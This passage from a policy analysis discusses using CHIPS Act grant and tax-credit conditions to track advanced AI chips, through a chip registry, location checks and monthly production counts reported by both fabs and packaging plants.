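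Some contracts also promise chips to the government. The GAO found that several applicants had agreed to commitments such as priority access to critical technologies for the Defense Department. The Secure Enclave programme goes further by paying Intel to make leading-edge chips for the armed forces and intelligence agencies under special security. This gives the government most of the benefits of a domestic fab, because the chips are in the country, American law applies to the plant, and the military has a claim on the output. The programme's chips would not quickly replace Nvidia's processors, because those are designed for TSMC's process.

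#### Chip tracking as a condition

Subsidy contracts could also help governments keep track of AI chips. Belfield proposes that the main producing countries start by giving each advanced AI chip a unique identity and recording every transfer in a registry. He thinks reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough at first. That list dates from 2024 and would now have to include newer owners of large data centres, such as SpaceX. He would then add a chain of custody, which makes the last recorded holder responsible for a missing chip, and random audits from the fab to the data centre.

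Belfield's later steps would change the chips themselves, possibly by adding location checks and limiting the speed of connections between chips. The speed limits would make it harder for a smuggler's customers to join thousands of chips for training. Barnett wants chips that stop working unless their location is verified, using a check that owners can't switch off. Both would have governments require chipmakers to include such features.

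The government could use a foundry's grant contract to support the registry more easily than to require location checks. TSMC knows how many AI processors it makes and for whom, and could report this as a condition of its grant. Nvidia would have to design the location check, but it has no CHIPS grant for a plant to which the government could attach such a condition. If the government forbade TSMC to make AI chips without the check in Arizona, customers would have a reason to order from Taiwan instead. To prevent this, the condition would have to cover TSMC's fabs everywhere, as the limits on China cover plants outside the United States, and TSMC might prefer to repay the grant rather than accept that.

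Export licences avoid this problem because they apply to Nvidia's chips wherever TSMC makes them. They also cover the chips that leave the United States, which are the most likely to go missing. However, they do not provide a regular count from inside the fab.

Most of the large grants are already under contract, so new conditions would require renegotiation. The tax credit is a better place to add them, because Congress could attach a reporting duty if it extends the credit beyond 2026. The new research money could also help. Cytera notes that OBSIDIA, one of the seven companies in the July 2026 letters of intent, is developing software to spot counterfeit or malicious components.

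A reasonable first condition would be that the fab and the packaging plant each report a monthly count of AI processors by customer. The two counts should match after allowing for yield. A company that wanted to hide 850 wafers would have to falsify records in two places, often in two countries.
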